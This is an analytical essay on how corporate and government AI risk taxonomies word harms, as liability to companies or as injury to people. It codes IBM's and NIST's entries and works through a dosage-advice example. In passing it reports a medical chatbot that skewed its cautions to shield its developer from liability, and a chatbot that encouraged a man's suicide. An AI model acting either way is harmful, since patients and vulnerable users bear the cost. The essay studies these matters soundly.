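# How liability framing in corporate AI risk taxonomies shapes what gets measured

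## What does it mean to describe an AI harm as a liability?

A risk taxonomy is a list of the harms a technology might cause, sorted into categories. Many now exist for artificial intelligence (AI), particularly for large language models, the text-producing systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT. Academics have written general taxonomies and narrower ones on subjects such as psychological harm or public health. Government bodies, including the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), publish lists and broader frameworks. Some companies, including IBM, publish a taxonomy for their customers, called a risk atlas. Zhou, Tu and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond "AI Can Make Mistakes"*, observe that these lists are written for researchers, developers and regulators, and that nobody yet knows how useful the contents would be to the people who bear the risks.

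The same chatbot error can appear on one list as an injury to a patient and on another as a lawsuit against a company. This difference in wording is weak evidence that the lists rank harms differently, or that the wording causes some harms to go unmeasured. Two companies could describe a harm in quite different language and still give it the same priority and the same test.

### From a listed risk to a safeguard

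An entry on a list changes nothing until people inside an organisation act on it, usually in steps. They choose a metric, a number that stands in for the risk, such as the share of a chatbot's medical answers that contain a dangerous error. They build a test to produce that number, often a benchmark, which is a fixed set of test items with a scoring rule. They set a threshold, the value at which someone must act. Then they pick a safeguard, such as a filter, a refusal, a warning or a design change. *What is AI risk management?*, an undated explainer by Badman on IBM's website, lists the four functions of the NIST framework as Govern, Map, Measure and Manage, and the last three follow much the same order as these steps.

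OpenAI has publicly described part of such a chain. Its Model Spec sets out how the company wants its models to behave. According to OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026), staff train models towards the Spec and evaluate them against it, and the company has released a set of test scenarios meant to cover as many of the Spec's assertions as possible. A concern written into the Spec therefore has a fair chance of being tested, while one left out is tested only if the company's other, more targeted evaluations cover it.

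### The two framings

Liability framing describes a harm by its possible consequences for the company, such as fines, lawsuits, lost business or reputational damage. Welfare framing describes a harm by what it does to the people who suffer it, whether or not the company faces any consequences. Both terms refer to wording and don't imply a motive. For example, a manager who cares a great deal about patients may still record a risk as "regulatory exposure", and a company worried about lawsuits may describe harms by their effects on users.

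Badman's general definition leans towards the company's perspective, describing AI risk as a measure of how likely a threat is to affect an organisation and how much damage it would do. OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025) gives both framings in its opening, where one aim is to prevent serious harm to users or others and the next is to maintain the company's licence to operate "by protecting it from legal and reputational harm". The same event can cause both kinds of harm, as when a leak of medical records humiliates patients and also brings a fine.

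Comparing whole lists of risks requires a rule that two readers would apply to the same entry in the same way. A simple rule codes each entry by whether it names harm to people only, harm to the company only, both, or neither. An entry about a chatbot giving wrong dosage advice could receive any of the four codes, depending on its wording.

| Code | How the entry might read |
|---|---|
| People only | A user follows wrong dosage advice and takes a dangerous amount of a drug. |
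| Company only | Medical answers may expose the company to lawsuits and regulatory action. |
| Both | Wrong dosage advice injures a user, who then sues the company. |
| Neither | The model produces inaccurate drug information. |

Badman's explainer contains examples of all four categories. The entry on algorithmic bias mentions discriminatory hiring and unequal access to financial services, but no consequences for the company (people only). The one on regulatory compliance mentions fines and penalties (company only). The entry on adversarial attacks, in which someone manipulates a system's inputs, mentions incorrect predictions but doesn't specify who suffers from them (neither). The data privacy entry is harder to code. It mentions breaches of sensitive personal data and the legal trouble they bring to organisations, so it counts as both if a breach is a harm in itself, but as company only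 if the coding requires a stated injury. The example also shows why each entry has to be coded separately, since a company-centred definition at the top of a page is a poor guide to how the entries below it describe harm.

### Wrong dosage advice, step by step

Suppose an elderly woman with failing kidneys asks a chatbot how much of a drug to take. Her body clears the drug slowly, so she needs less than the usual dose. The chatbot recommends the usual dose, and she takes it. Chatbots do make medication errors. *Performance comparison of large language models for medication counseling* reports that the chatbot Doubao advised a two-hour gap between the HIV drug rilpivirine and an antacid, when clinical guidelines require four hours.

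A team that starts from the company-only entry in the table is worried about a claim in court, so it would naturally want proof on file that the chatbot told the user not to rely on it. Its metric becomes the share of medical answers that lack a disclaimer. The test is easy to run, since it only takes a few hundred questions and a search of the replies for set phrases. The threshold might be one missing disclaimer in a hundred, and the safeguard is a disclaimer at the end of every reply. None of these measures would detect the woman's overdose if the chatbot's reply included the disclaimer.

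*A Systematic Analysis of Declining Medical Safety Messaging in Generative AI Models* (Sharma, Alaa and Daneshjou, 2025) measured how often models explicitly state that they are not medical professionals. Models from five developers answered 500 medical questions three times each. Advice to consult a physician did not count as a disclaimer. The share of answers with a disclaimer fell from 26.3% for the single 2022 model in the sample to 0.97% for the 2025 models. Questions about medication safety and drug interactions had the lowest rate of any category, at 2.5% across all years.

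But Sharma and colleagues are academics, and they counted disclaimers because they feared that confident answers would mislead patients, so the metric is not unique to liability framing. They also found that disclaimers had disappeared, which is hard to explain if disclaimers are simply legal protection, because a company that relied on them would be unlikely to let them vanish. Companies may have moved that protection to the standing notices that consumer products commonly display, such as "AI can make mistakes". The study could not detect these notices because it queried the models through APIs.

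A team that starts from the people-only entry will first want to know whether the dose was right. *AI Chatbot Answers for Drug Dosing Adjustments According to Renal Function* (Barbonus, Sultzer and Bertsche, 2026) scored 1,600 chatbot answers about the medication of 100 geriatric patients. Of a maximum of 21 points, 20 are for completeness, sources and correct dosing, and disclaimers and referrals to professionals fall under an item worth one. The study separately rated how much harm an answer could do, from none to death, if a physician received it as pharmaceutical advice. This rating comes much closer than a count of disclaimers to measuring harm to the woman and her kidneys, but it is still a judgement about text, since nobody took drugs on the basis of the answers.

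To find out what people do after reading a chatbot's advice, researchers have to track those people. Chen, Li and colleagues (2026) did this in *Directional AI Advice*. Over one month in 2025, they randomised 12,498 online appointments at a public hospital in Sichuan, China, so that each had an even chance of including access to a medical chatbot. The chatbot attached cautions to about 70% of its mentions of general medicines and 88% of its mentions of antibiotics. When it recommended diagnostic tests, it gave no caution 94.5% of the time. Treatment moved in the same direction as the advice. Where patients had access, the share of visits with a prescription fell by 4.6 percentage points, from 87%, and the share with a diagnostic test rose by 2.7 points, from 23%. These are averages over everyone with access, though patients used the chatbot before only 17% of those visits.

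Chen and colleagues attribute the lopsided advice to liability. The developer can be held liable for a drug recommendation that goes wrong, whereas the patient and the health system pay for an unnecessary test. This explanation is partly inference, because the study randomised access to the chatbot, not its degree of legal caution, and Chen and colleagues accept that the same caution protects users from acting on unsupervised medical advice. Following the patients also didn't settle whether they were better off. Fewer prescriptions could mean less overtreatment or some missed care, and Chen and colleagues decline to say which effect was larger. Still, a team that only counted disclaimers would not have known that prescribing had changed.

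Even for warnings themselves, presence and effect are separate quantities. Zhou and colleagues gave 500 people either a generic disclaimer or a structured explanation of the risks of language models, then asked about health information. The structured version lowered trust by 0.45 standard deviations, a moderate effect. It did not make people more confident about deciding when to rely on a chatbot, and that decision is the one the woman in the example got wrong. (Everyone in the experiment saw some warning, so it cannot show what the generic line achieves compared with silence.)

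The wording of the entry does not logically require any of these choices. A lawyer who expects a disclaimer to fail in a wrongful-death suit has good reason to measure wrong doses, and a welfare-minded team with no money may settle for counting disclaimers because that is cheap. At most, the wording plausibly brings one metric to mind first and makes it look sufficient.

### Why the wording might matter

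In *The Risk Management of Everything* (2004), Michael Power, a professor of accounting at the London School of Economics, gave a general reason to expect this effect. He starts with auditors, whose job is to deal with the risk that a company's accounts are materially wrong, which he calls the primary risk. Over time, audit firms also began to manage a secondary risk, the financial and reputational losses they might suffer themselves. Power argues that professions, insurers and governments have done the same.

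Power describes a bureaucratic process in which each new rule requires visible proof of compliance. Staff document more and start to worry about departing from the procedure as well as about the danger it was meant to address, so their attention shifts from the danger to the paperwork. Power does not blame individuals, because each step is rational for the person who takes it. One of his examples is the university reference, which has become so bland that employers hire consultants to find out about candidates. He also complains of "the depressing ubiquity of disclaimer paragraphs". In his terms, the share of answers without a disclaimer measures a secondary risk, while the share with a wrong dose measures a primary one.

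Power bases the diagnosis in his lecture on illustrations and does not measure how far attention has moved. He also doubts that liability law is the main cause of the shift. He thinks defensive habits are now part of how organisations operate, and that changing the law would reduce them only slightly. If he is right, liability framing in a risk taxonomy could outlast the legal exposure that prompted it.

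In *Algorithmic Impact Assessments and Accountability*, Metcalf, Moss and colleagues (2021) raise a related worry about impact assessments, which are reports on a project's likely effects. They argue that an "impact" is a construct, a proxy for harm that institutions agree on so that they can measure something and hold somebody to account. An environmental assessment, for example, estimates how much pollution a project will add to a river, but does not measure the disease and inedible crops that people go on to suffer. Some gap between proxy and harm is unavoidable, but the danger is that people stop checking how wide it has become.

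Metcalf and colleagues give the example of Facebook in Myanmar. In 2018 the company had a consultancy, Business for Social Responsibility, assess its effect on human rights there, after accusations that the platform had played a key role in a conflict that forced 650,000 Rohingya refugees to flee to Bangladesh. The consultants found "actual impact" on rights such as security, privacy and freedom of expression. According to Metcalf and colleagues, the report mentioned genocide twice and did not mention the refugee crisis.

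In Myanmar the categories were human rights, which are already about people's welfare, and the drift came afterwards. This suggests that rewriting a taxonomy's liability entries in terms of people may not fix it. Metcalf and colleagues put more weight on who judges the result. Accountability, as they define it, needs a forum with the power to demand changes. A company that acts as its own forum can end up setting its own definitions of impact, until the assessment is little more than a formality. The two framings can also appear in the same form. The Canadian government's questionnaire for automated decision systems includes questions about whether a decision's effects are reversible and whether the project is subject to frequent litigation.

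### The view that wording is only packaging

Anyone who has had to ask a board for money may think this concern is overstated, because "legal exposure" is just the phrase that gets a safety team a hearing. On this view, the head of the team knows that patients could die, but she writes about lawsuits because finance directors respond to them. Once she has her budget, she builds the test she wanted from the start, and the wording has no further influence on what anyone measures.

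Power concedes part of this. He grants that one can argue the primary and secondary risks are identical for organisations whose main assets are their brand and reputation, and a chatbot developer whose users stop trusting it is arguably in that position. OpenAI's account of its own process also fits. OpenAI says that legal and communications staff contribute to the Model Spec alongside researchers, and that it values the document partly as a shared vocabulary across departments. *An Institutional View Of Algorithmic Impact Assessments* is more guarded in its optimism. It expects liability avoidance and the profit motive to obstruct early attention to social effects, but holds that the assessments may still help change the industry's culture over time.

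The packaging view is hard to test from outside because budget requests are private, but it has a weak point. *Reputational risk as a logic of organizing in late modernity* (Power, Scheytt and colleagues, 2009) treats reputational risk as a logic of organisational attention, and the head of the safety team went to the board to get attention. She can present a dosage test as protection against lawsuits because an overdose has an identifiable victim who may well sue. She could not make the same case for measuring the extra diagnostic tests in Sichuan. If some of those were needless, patients and the health system paid for them, but nobody is likely to sue a chatbot developer over that. Where funding depends on describing a harm as a liability, work on this sort of harm gets none, however good her intentions.

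## How do company risk atlases describe harm?

Some companies publish their risk lists for customers, so anyone can check the wording. IBM's list is especially useful because the company rewrote it. The original appeared in *Foundation models*, a white paper that IBM's AI Ethics Board published in February 2024. Foundation models, such as the ones behind chatbots, are large models that people can adapt to many tasks. The white paper became the basis for an online catalogue, the AI Risk Atlas. IBM researchers printed the catalogue's text in a paper, *AI Risk Atlas* (Bagehorn, Brimijoin and colleagues, 2025), in March 2025 and again, with additions, in July. IBM kept most of the 2024 risks but often gave a different reason for worrying about them.

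### Counting the 2024 entries

IBM's 2024 list is a table of 49 entries. Each has a name, a short description, a tag for whether the risk is old, amplified or new, and an answer to the question "Why is this a concern?" It makes sense to apply the four-way coding to these answers, because IBM explains there what is bad about each risk.

Only harm stated in IBM's answer counts, so a leak of personal data is a harm to people only if IBM also states how the leak affects them. Disruption to operations counts as harm to business. Harm mentioned only in the descriptions or in the press examples later in the paper does not count.

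| Part of the list | Business only | Both | People only | Neither | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Input (training data and prompts) | 16 | 1 | 0 | 2 | 19 |
| Output | 4 | 10 | 1 | 2 | 17 |
| Challenges (governance, law, society) | 3 | 1 | 4 | 5 | 13 |
| Whole list | 23 | 12 | 5 | 9 | 49 |

On this coding, 35 of the 49 entries mention harm to business and 17 mention harm to people. Eight entries are debatable. The informed consent entry warns that collecting data without permission might be unethical even where it is legal, and then mentions reputational risk. It counts as business only, though a reader could reasonably see the data's owner as a victim. The environment entry mentions carbon emissions and water that is no longer available for other uses, and it counts as neither. The other six are personal information in data, confidential data in prompts, unexplainable output, accountability,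 legal accountability and plagiarism. However a reader settles all eight, more entries mention harm to business (34 to 38) than harm to people (17 to 22).

Most of the business-only entries are about inputs. This is partly because of the subject, since a description of breaking a data-transfer law would naturally mention fines. But IBM treats some risks with an obvious human victim the same way. Reidentification means working out who somebody is from data stripped of names and other identifiers. It can harm a patient whose employer learns of a diagnosis this way, yet IBM's answer covers only the need for a privacy review and the penalties for business.

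Once a model's output reaches somebody, IBM usually mentions that person as well as the company. Of the seven entries on societal impact, only the one on the exploitation of data workers mentions business. The others include job losses, the loss of cultural diversity and students who use AI to avoid learning. As with the extra diagnostic tests in Sichuan, hardly anyone could sue a developer over these harms. Liability framing therefore did not keep such harms off IBM's list, though it may have affected the list in other ways.

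Much of the count also comes from one sentence that IBM repeats in 22 entries, changing at most a word or two. In it, IBM warns that business entities could face "fines, reputational harms, disruption to operations, and other legal consequences". It gives this warning for deepfakes, insecure code, copyright infringement and poor working conditions, without saying which law applies or how large a fine might be. IBM introduces the list by distinguishing legal risks from risks of "an ethical nature", but uses the same legal warning for both.

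A sentence that fits 22 risks equally well doesn't help readers choose between them, and it is weak evidence that anyone at IBM thought carefully about liability for each one. Boilerplate can still shape what readers expect in a risk assessment, but the figure of 35 probably overstates how much legal thinking went into the list.

### Dangerous use, dangerous advice and over-reliance

IBM defines "dangerous use" as using a model with the sole intention of harming people. Its answer to why this is a concern is only the stock sentence, which mentions harm to businesses but not to people. IBM may have seen no need to repeat what the description already says about people, and a coding that ignores descriptions is limited because it misses this. Even so, someone who reads the answer to find out what is at stake will learn only about the company's losses.

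The entry on "dangerous advice" has the opposite slant. IBM describes a model that gives advice without enough information, and a person who acts on it or worries about a problem they don't have, but doesn't mention business. The woman with failing kidneys in the dosage example could fall under this entry, and she or her family would be obvious plaintiffs. If IBM had written the list mainly with lawsuits in mind, this is one of the first places it should have warned about them.

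In IBM's entry on over-reliance, a person trusts a model too much and makes a poor decision, which can harm people and can also cause a business financial, reputational and legal harm. This causal account is more useful for designing a test than the other two entries because researchers could check its steps. For example, they could measure how often people accept wrong answers and how bad the resulting decisions are.

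The press examples in the white paper often describe harm to people more concretely than the entries they illustrate. Under toxicity, IBM describes a Belgian man who died by suicide after six weeks of talking to a chatbot that encouraged him to end his life. Under human exploitation, it cites a report in *Time* that workers labelling toxic content on OpenAI's behalf took home between about $1.32 and $2 an hour. Other examples are lawsuits, including the *New York Times* case against OpenAI and Microsoft. Together, the examples give a fuller picture of human harm than the coding suggests, but IBM gives none for dangerous use, dangerous advice or over-reliance.

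### What IBM changed in 2025

Of the 67 entries in the March 2025 text, only the one on jailbreaking (bypassing the restrictions a developer has built into a model) still contains the warning about fines. Two others, on poor accuracy and on choosing the wrong metric for a risk, mention "societal, reputational, or financial harm". The table compares IBM's reasons for concern in the two texts.

| Risk | February 2024 | March 2025 |
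|---|---|---|
| Dangerous use | Fines and other consequences for business | Training data may include information on harming others, so the model needs evaluation and governance |
| Dangerous advice (renamed "incomplete advice") | A person might act on the advice or worry needlessly | The same, with medical, financial and legal advice as examples |
| Over- or under-reliance | Poor decisions that harm people and bring losses to business | Poor decisions with unspecified "negative consequences" |
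| Reidentification | Privacy review, and penalties for business | Some features of the training data make reidentification more likely |
| Data privacy rights | Breaches of privacy law, expensive retraining, and penalties for business | Expensive retraining |
| Jailbreaking | Penalties for business, depending on what the attack reveals | Benefits to the attacker, and penalties for business |

IBM mostly did not add material about harm to people when it cut material about liability. Of the 12 entries that mentioned harm to both people and business in 2024, nine now mention only harm to people. The hallucination entry still mentions both, while the entries for over-reliance and non-disclosure (failing to tell people that AI produced something) now mention neither. When IBM cut the sentence about business losses from the over-reliance entry, it also cut the statement that bad decisions can harm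 people.

The 23 business-only entries changed differently, and none of them added harm to people. IBM removed informed consent from the list. Only data privacy rights and prompt-based attacks still mention harm to the company, and IBM split the latter into several entries, including jailbreaking. The other 20 no longer mention harm to anyone, including the company. In the entries on data law, for example, IBM replaced the threat of fines with the technical problem that legal restrictions may leave developers with less representative training data.

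In the full March text, about seven of the 67 entries mention harm to business, 19 mention harm to people, three mention both and 44 mention neither. The share that mentions business fell from 71% to about 10%, and the share that mentions people fell slightly, from 35% to 28%. If leaks and other implied harms are counted, the share for people is a little under half in both versions. New technical entries explain only part of the growth in "neither", as the changes to the 20 rewritten entries show.

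This is a mixed improvement for anyone who has to turn an entry into a test. A compliance officer could at least learn from the 2024 entry on reidentification that somebody thought it mattered, and why. The 2025 entry amounts to a statement that certain data makes reidentification more likely. The officer has to work out what the harm is, and might well fall back on regulatory penalties, which are familiar and already part of the job. Removing liability language leaves an entry without a reason the risk matters, unless somebody adds a welfare framing.

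Even without mentioning fines, IBM's entry on data privacy rights describes harm from the company's point of view. The entry concerns people who want to opt out of data collection, see their data or have it removed. IBM's remaining concern is that a removal request might force an organisation to retrain its model at great expense, which makes the person exercising a right the source of the problem.

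IBM's web pages suggest roughly when the rewording happened. An undated version of the page *Dangerous use risk for AI* has the 2024 definition with a new instruction that such a model "must be properly governed", because business might otherwise face fines and other consequences. This appears to be an intermediate draft. The version last updated on 12 December 2024 keeps the instruction but omits the reason. The March text also gives the instruction without the reason in its entries on dangerous use, disinformation, toxicity and deepfakes.

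The remaining warning about fines under jailbreaking may be a leftover. An undated IBM web page on jailbreaking doesn't mention fines, and Bagehorn and colleagues had also removed the warning from their text by July.

Neither version of their paper explains the rewording, and the wording alone doesn't reveal the reason. Someone could have cut the sentence because it appeared 22 times, or because a lawyer objected to it. Some of the text is also plainly accidental. In March, the entry on extraction attacks (attempts to copy a model) described a different attack, and the entry on prompt priming described the danger of jailbreaking. The team had fixed both by July but seems to have made a new mistake, since the general entry on human agency, which used to be about misinformation, now repeats the text about AI agents. With this much copying and pasting, changes across dozens of entries are more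 reliable evidence than any single entry.

### What the atlas adds on AI agents

An AI agent is a program that chooses actions in pursuit of a goal and can carry them out. The 7 February 2025 version of IBM's online *AI risk atlas* has no group of agent risks. In March, IBM's AI Ethics Board published a second white paper, *AI agents* (2025), which lists 22 risks, challenges and societal impacts. The July version of the atlas added all 22 as a new category, along with six new entries on prompt attacks, bringing the total to 95.

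The agents paper has no column explaining why each risk is a concern. For most entries, IBM instead explains why agents create or worsen the risk, such as their ability to act without continuous human oversight. IBM covers legal consequences in one general sentence before the tables, noting that some of the risks may bring legal and regulatory action as well as reputational and operational consequences. This is arguably better than repeating the point in 22 separate entries, because it leaves room in them for other information.

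Every atlas entry has a stated concern, so Bagehorn and colleagues had to write one for each of the 22 agent risks. Eleven mention harm to people, and three of those also mention harm to the owner or the company. None mentions fines or reputational damage. Several are specific about what people might suffer. The entry on human dignity, for instance, describes workers who feel devalued because they come to see an agent as better at their job, a harm that seems unlikely to lead to a lawsuit.

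Other agent entries focus more on operational problems. The one on redundant actions is mostly about wasted computing power and rising costs. The entry on agents that share private information with the wrong person includes among its concerns harm to the model's owner, the user or others, and that privacy incidents "might overwhelm company resources". IBM's *unauthorized use*, a web page on attackers who gain control of an agent, lists degraded systems, stolen data and exhausted resources before a final sentence on possible harm to others.

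The six new prompt-attack entries all contain the warning that the resulting content "may cause harms for the user or others". Counting these, 17 of the 28 entries added in July mention harm to people, a much higher share than in the March text, so IBM's newest writing does put more emphasis on the people affected. But this wording is also a stock sentence, and it is as vague about injuries as the old one was about fines. A tester would still need to decide which users, which others and what sort of harm it covers.

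### Who reads the atlas, and what they do with it

IBM's *Expanding on ethical considerations of foundation models* describes the 2024 table as showing why the risks are a concern and why they matter when people develop, release and use models. The white paper is written for business readers. Its executive summary begins with a survey in which organisations named the main trust concerns that were barriers to investment in generative AI. Cybersecurity came first at 57%, followed by privacy at 51% and accuracy at 47%. Later pages promote IBM's governance software and consulting services.

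Bagehorn and colleagues describe the atlas as a starting point for conversations with enterprises that are considering AI. Business owners, compliance officers and ethics officers often have to approve a system for a particular purpose before it is used. They can use the atlas to decide which risks apply, then plan a response with software, human oversight or both. If they decide a risk doesn't apply, the organisation can record that decision to help show that it has a governance process.

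The "business entities" in the old stock sentence are therefore largely IBM's customers. IBM was telling a hospital or a bank what might happen to it, and said much less about its own exposure as a developer. This helps explain the 2024 wording, since a buyer who asks what could go wrong for them is likely to want an answer about fines. Liability framing in a risk atlas can thus be advice or a sales pitch to deployers, without being evidence of what the developer fears for itself.

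Recording that a risk doesn't apply is the kind of paperwork that worried Power. It may be sensible, because a company with an internal coding assistant has no reason to test it for bad dosage advice. But it also makes the atlas a checklist for proving that someone considered each risk, and a vague entry works about as well as a precise one for that purpose.

IBM has since built software around the atlas. *Risk Atlas Nexus* (Vejsbjerg, Nair and colleagues, 2026) presents an open-source system meant to help companies move from defining risks to acting on them. A user describes a planned AI application and chooses a risk taxonomy. A language model selects and prioritises the relevant risks, and the user reviews its choices. For each risk, the system displays a definition, similar risks from other taxonomies, possible controls and related benchmarks. The user can download the results to discuss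 with colleagues or pass to developers.

The five people who wrote the paper also worked on the 2025 atlas, which had dropped almost all mention of fines. Yet they begin by saying that generative AI has risks that "can cause reputational harm or lead to legal or financial penalties", and give privacy, bias and the disclosure of confidential information as examples. They later define a risk as a state of uncertainty with the potential to cause harms, which could be harms to anybody. The liability framing therefore appears in the introduction, where they explain why a company should care, but not in the definition the system uses. This gives some support to the view that such wording affects only how the work is presented.

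The worked example is a chatbot that assesses patients' symptoms and gives advice. The system identifies risks including data privacy, information integrity and "confabulation", the NIST framework's term for what IBM calls hallucination. These labels describe failures of the data or the model. A team would still have to add the harm to patients, such as someone who stays at home with a serious illness because the chatbot gave false advice. The design makes this easier, since users can compare nine taxonomies or enter their own instead of relying on IBM's wording.

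Little is public about how much any of this affects what companies do. Bagehorn and colleagues report that many enterprise customers have used the atlas to reason about their systems, but don't say how many. Vejsbjerg and colleagues report more than 5,700 visits to the online demonstration, positive informal feedback, and strong customer interest after an exploratory integration with one of IBM's main products. Neither paper describes a customer going from an atlas entry to a finished test. The 2024 wording also remains in circulation, because IBM's project page for the atlas directs readers to the original white paper for more detail on the taxonomy.

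IBM can't be assumed to be typical of companies that sell AI governance tools. These companies have similar customers, which is a reason to expect them to write similarly about fines and reputation. But between February 2024 and March 2025, the share of IBM's entries that mention harm to business fell from about seven in ten to one in ten, while IBM was presumably selling to much the same customers. If the wording can change that much without a change in customers, then customers alone don't determine how a vendor writes about harm, and the only way to find out how other vendors describe it is to code their lists.

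## Whose harm do official frameworks count?

NIST, part of the US Department of Commerce, has no governance software to sell, so its guidance is a useful comparison with IBM's. Its *Artificial Intelligence Risk Management Framework (AI RMF 1.0)* (2023) is voluntary guidance for any organisation that designs, develops, deploys or uses AI. Congress called for the framework in a 2020 law, and NIST wrote it after public workshops and comments on two drafts. The framework covers harm to people whether or not a company loses money as a result, but the company decides how much of that harm to accept and which parts to measure.

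### Harm to people, organisations and ecosystems

NIST defines risk as a combination of an event's probability and the size of its consequences. A rare disaster and a common nuisance can therefore be risks of similar size, though NIST gives no formula for combining probability and consequences. The definition doesn't specify whose consequences count, but NIST says separately that individuals, groups, communities, organisations, society, the environment and the planet can all suffer harm. Hyperproof's *Navigating the NIST AI*, a blog post from a software vendor, lists the three groups in NIST's diagram of example harms as harm to people, to an organisation and to an ecosystem.

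In the dosage example, a team that follows the framework should consider both the woman's overdose and her lawsuit, but NIST offers no rule for weighing one against the other.

The people at risk also have a smaller role than NIST once seemed to intend. An early NIST concept paper named those who experience potential harm as one of four audiences and called them a "key motivating factor" for the guidance. In the 2023 version, the primary audience is the people who build, deploy and manage AI systems. Affected individuals and communities are in a separate audience with trade associations, researchers and advocacy groups, whose role is to inform the primary one. They can explain the context, help set boundaries and promote discussion of trade-offs. This consultation falls short of what Metcalf and colleagues mean by accountability, which requires a forum with the power to demand changes.

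### Who decides which risks matter

The practical part of the framework lists 72 desired outcomes under four functions. Govern covers setting up an organisation's policies, roles and culture. Map covers working out what a system is for, whom it could affect and how badly. Measure covers choosing metrics and running tests, and Manage covers deciding what to do about the results. Organisations may select from the list, which NIST does not intend as a checklist.

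A team that did the mapping properly would list the overdose, because NIST asks for the likelihood and magnitude of each impact, including impacts on individuals. How the organisation then handles that entry depends largely on its risk tolerance, which NIST defines as its readiness to bear a risk to achieve its objectives. NIST does not prescribe how much risk is acceptable.

The definition suits a bank that lends its own money, since the bank decides how much to risk and bears the loss. It suits the dosage chatbot less well, because the company sets the tolerance but an overdose harms the patient. NIST recognises this problem, writing that residual risk, the risk left after an organisation has applied its safeguards, "directly impacts end users or affected individuals and communities". Its remedy is to document that risk, so that the provider considers it fully and users learn about it.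 NIST also lists mitigating, transferring, avoiding and accepting as possible responses to a high-priority risk. A company can transfer the cost of a lawsuit to an insurer, but the patient would still be injured.

Risk tolerance also affects whom organisations consult. Under one Measure outcome, they consult domain experts, users and affected communities about their assessments "as necessary per organizational risk tolerance". Read literally, this means that a company with a high tolerance for some harm has less need to ask the people who would suffer it. Under another, less conditional outcome, end users and affected communities should be able to report problems and appeal against a system's decisions, and the organisation should incorporate their reports into its metrics.

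NIST treats the choice of what to measure similarly. It tells organisations to start with the most significant risks they have mapped, and to document the ones that "will not – or cannot – be measured". A team cannot measure a harm if no method exists, but a team that will not measure it has chosen not to, perhaps because of the expense or because it fears the result. NIST doesn't specify whether the record must give a reason, so a chatbot developer that wrote "we will not measure unnecessary diagnostic tests" would arguably have achieved the outcome NIST describes.

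Such records would be the best available evidence on whether liability framing leaves harms unmeasured, because a researcher could check whether the harms on a company's "will not" list were mostly ones nobody could sue over. But the outcome requires only documentation, and companies have little reason to publish a list of harms they decided to ignore.

This discretion has limits, which concern harm to people more than financial loss. NIST writes that organisations should safely stop developing or deploying a system when severe harms are occurring, significant ones are imminent or catastrophic risks are present. It also says that risks of serious injury or death call for the most urgent attention. A company that took this advice would put the overdose near the top of its list whatever its lawyers thought. It would have much more freedom over milder or more diffuse harms, such as needless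 tests or a gradual loss of skill among doctors who rely on a chatbot.

NIST probably couldn't have avoided leaving organisations some freedom. The same document has to serve a firm that recommends films and a hospital that recommends drugs, and no single acceptable error rate would suit both. NIST also usefully warns that because institutions develop metrics, a metric may reflect things unrelated to the underlying harm, and that people can oversimplify or game it. It adds that the communities who suffer a harm may not be the system's users, and that an organisation shouldn't conclude a risk is low because it can't measure it.

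It is unclear whether any of this changes what companies do. In 2023 NIST left evaluating the framework's effectiveness for later, and acknowledged that using it would not by itself give organisations the right incentives.

NIST's newer advice on testing gives organisations similar freedom. In August 2026, NIST released a draft on test, evaluation, verification and validation (TEVV), *The TEVV-Athlon Framework for Evaluating AI Systems* (2026). The American National Standards Institute's notice *NIST Seeks Comments on New AI Evaluation Framework* (2026) describes the draft as a four-stage method for building assessments around an organisation's own testing objectives, as an alternative to one-size-fits-all tests. A customised test of a dosage chatbot could include elderly patients with failing kidneys, whom a general medical benchmark might leave out. But a company that never made over-reliance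 one of its objectives would have no reason to test for it.

### The 12 risks of generative AI

The framework contains no list of AI risks comparable to IBM's, but NIST published one for generative AI in July 2024. That document, *Artificial Intelligence Risk Management Framework* (2024), usually known as the Generative AI Profile, defines 12 risks in a sentence or two each and then describes them at greater length.

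The table codes the longer descriptions by the same rule as the IBM count, so a harm counts only if NIST states it. Harm to society counts as harm to people because NIST groups the two together. Harm to ecosystems has its own code.

| Risk | Harm in NIST's longer description | Code |
|---|---|---|
| Chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons | Easier access to weapons, with no victim mentioned | None stated |
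| Confabulation | False content leads doctors to wrong diagnoses or treatments | People |
| Dangerous, violent or hateful content | Distress among users, and violence that such content may encourage | People |
| Data privacy | Extortion, loss of dignity and adverse decisions about individuals | People |
| Environmental impacts | Energy use and carbon emissions | Ecosystem |
| Harmful bias and homogenisation | Discrimination and worse outcomes for some groups, with organisations also in the list of victims | People and organisations |
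| Human-AI configuration | Over-reliance and negative psychological effects | People |
| Information integrity | Loss of public trust in true information, and fraudulent impersonation | People |
| Information security | Theft of proprietary data, and malicious code running on other people's machines | Organisations |
| Intellectual property | Possible copyright infringement, with no victim mentioned | None stated |
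| Obscene, degrading or abusive content | Psychological, emotional and physical harm, including suicidal thoughts | People |
| Value chain and component integration | Less transparency and accountability, and errors in components from suppliers | None stated |

Seven of the 12 descriptions mention harm to people and two mention harm to organisations. IBM's list, published five months earlier, covered much the same technology, but 17 of its 49 entries mentioned harm to people and 35 mentioned harm to business. The technology alone therefore can't explain why IBM mentioned harm to business so often.

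However, part of the gap exists because NIST gives most risks several paragraphs, which leaves room to mention victims, while IBM's answers were usually a sentence or two. In NIST's own short definitions, only three to five of the 12 risks involve a stated harm to people, depending on whether over-reliance and advice to self-harm count as harms in themselves. That is 25% to 42%, close to IBM's 35%.

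The difference in liability language is more robust. None of NIST's definitions or descriptions mentions fines, lawsuits against a company or damage to its reputation, even where NIST discusses the law, for example when it explains that copying may not qualify as fair use or that some abusive imagery is illegal.

The entry on weapons shows why we shouldn't read too much into any of these codes. It states no victim, presumably because NIST saw no need to explain why killing thousands of people with a biological weapon would be bad. In this case, the entry with no stated victim also comes with more specific testing advice than confabulation, whose description centres on patients. NIST suggests that organisations have a test plan before they develop highly capable models, and that they check periodically for misuse of weapons information and for offensive hacking abilities. For confabulation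 and two other risks, the same group of actions includes setting minimum performance thresholds, but NIST leaves the figures to the organisation.

NIST also suggests factors for organisations to consider when they sort generative AI risks into tiers. These include harm to fundamental rights or public safety, psychological effects, security vulnerabilities and unequal impact on different groups, but not financial loss to the organisation. These factors are better evidence about priorities than the descriptions are, because they directly concern how risks are ranked, though an organisation can still add financial loss.

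Some gaps in the profile have explanations unrelated to framing. It omits more speculative risks because NIST restricted it to those with existing evidence. Its suggested actions mostly cover governance, the origin of digital content, testing before release and the disclosure of incidents because the working group concentrated on those subjects.

### The same harm in front of executives

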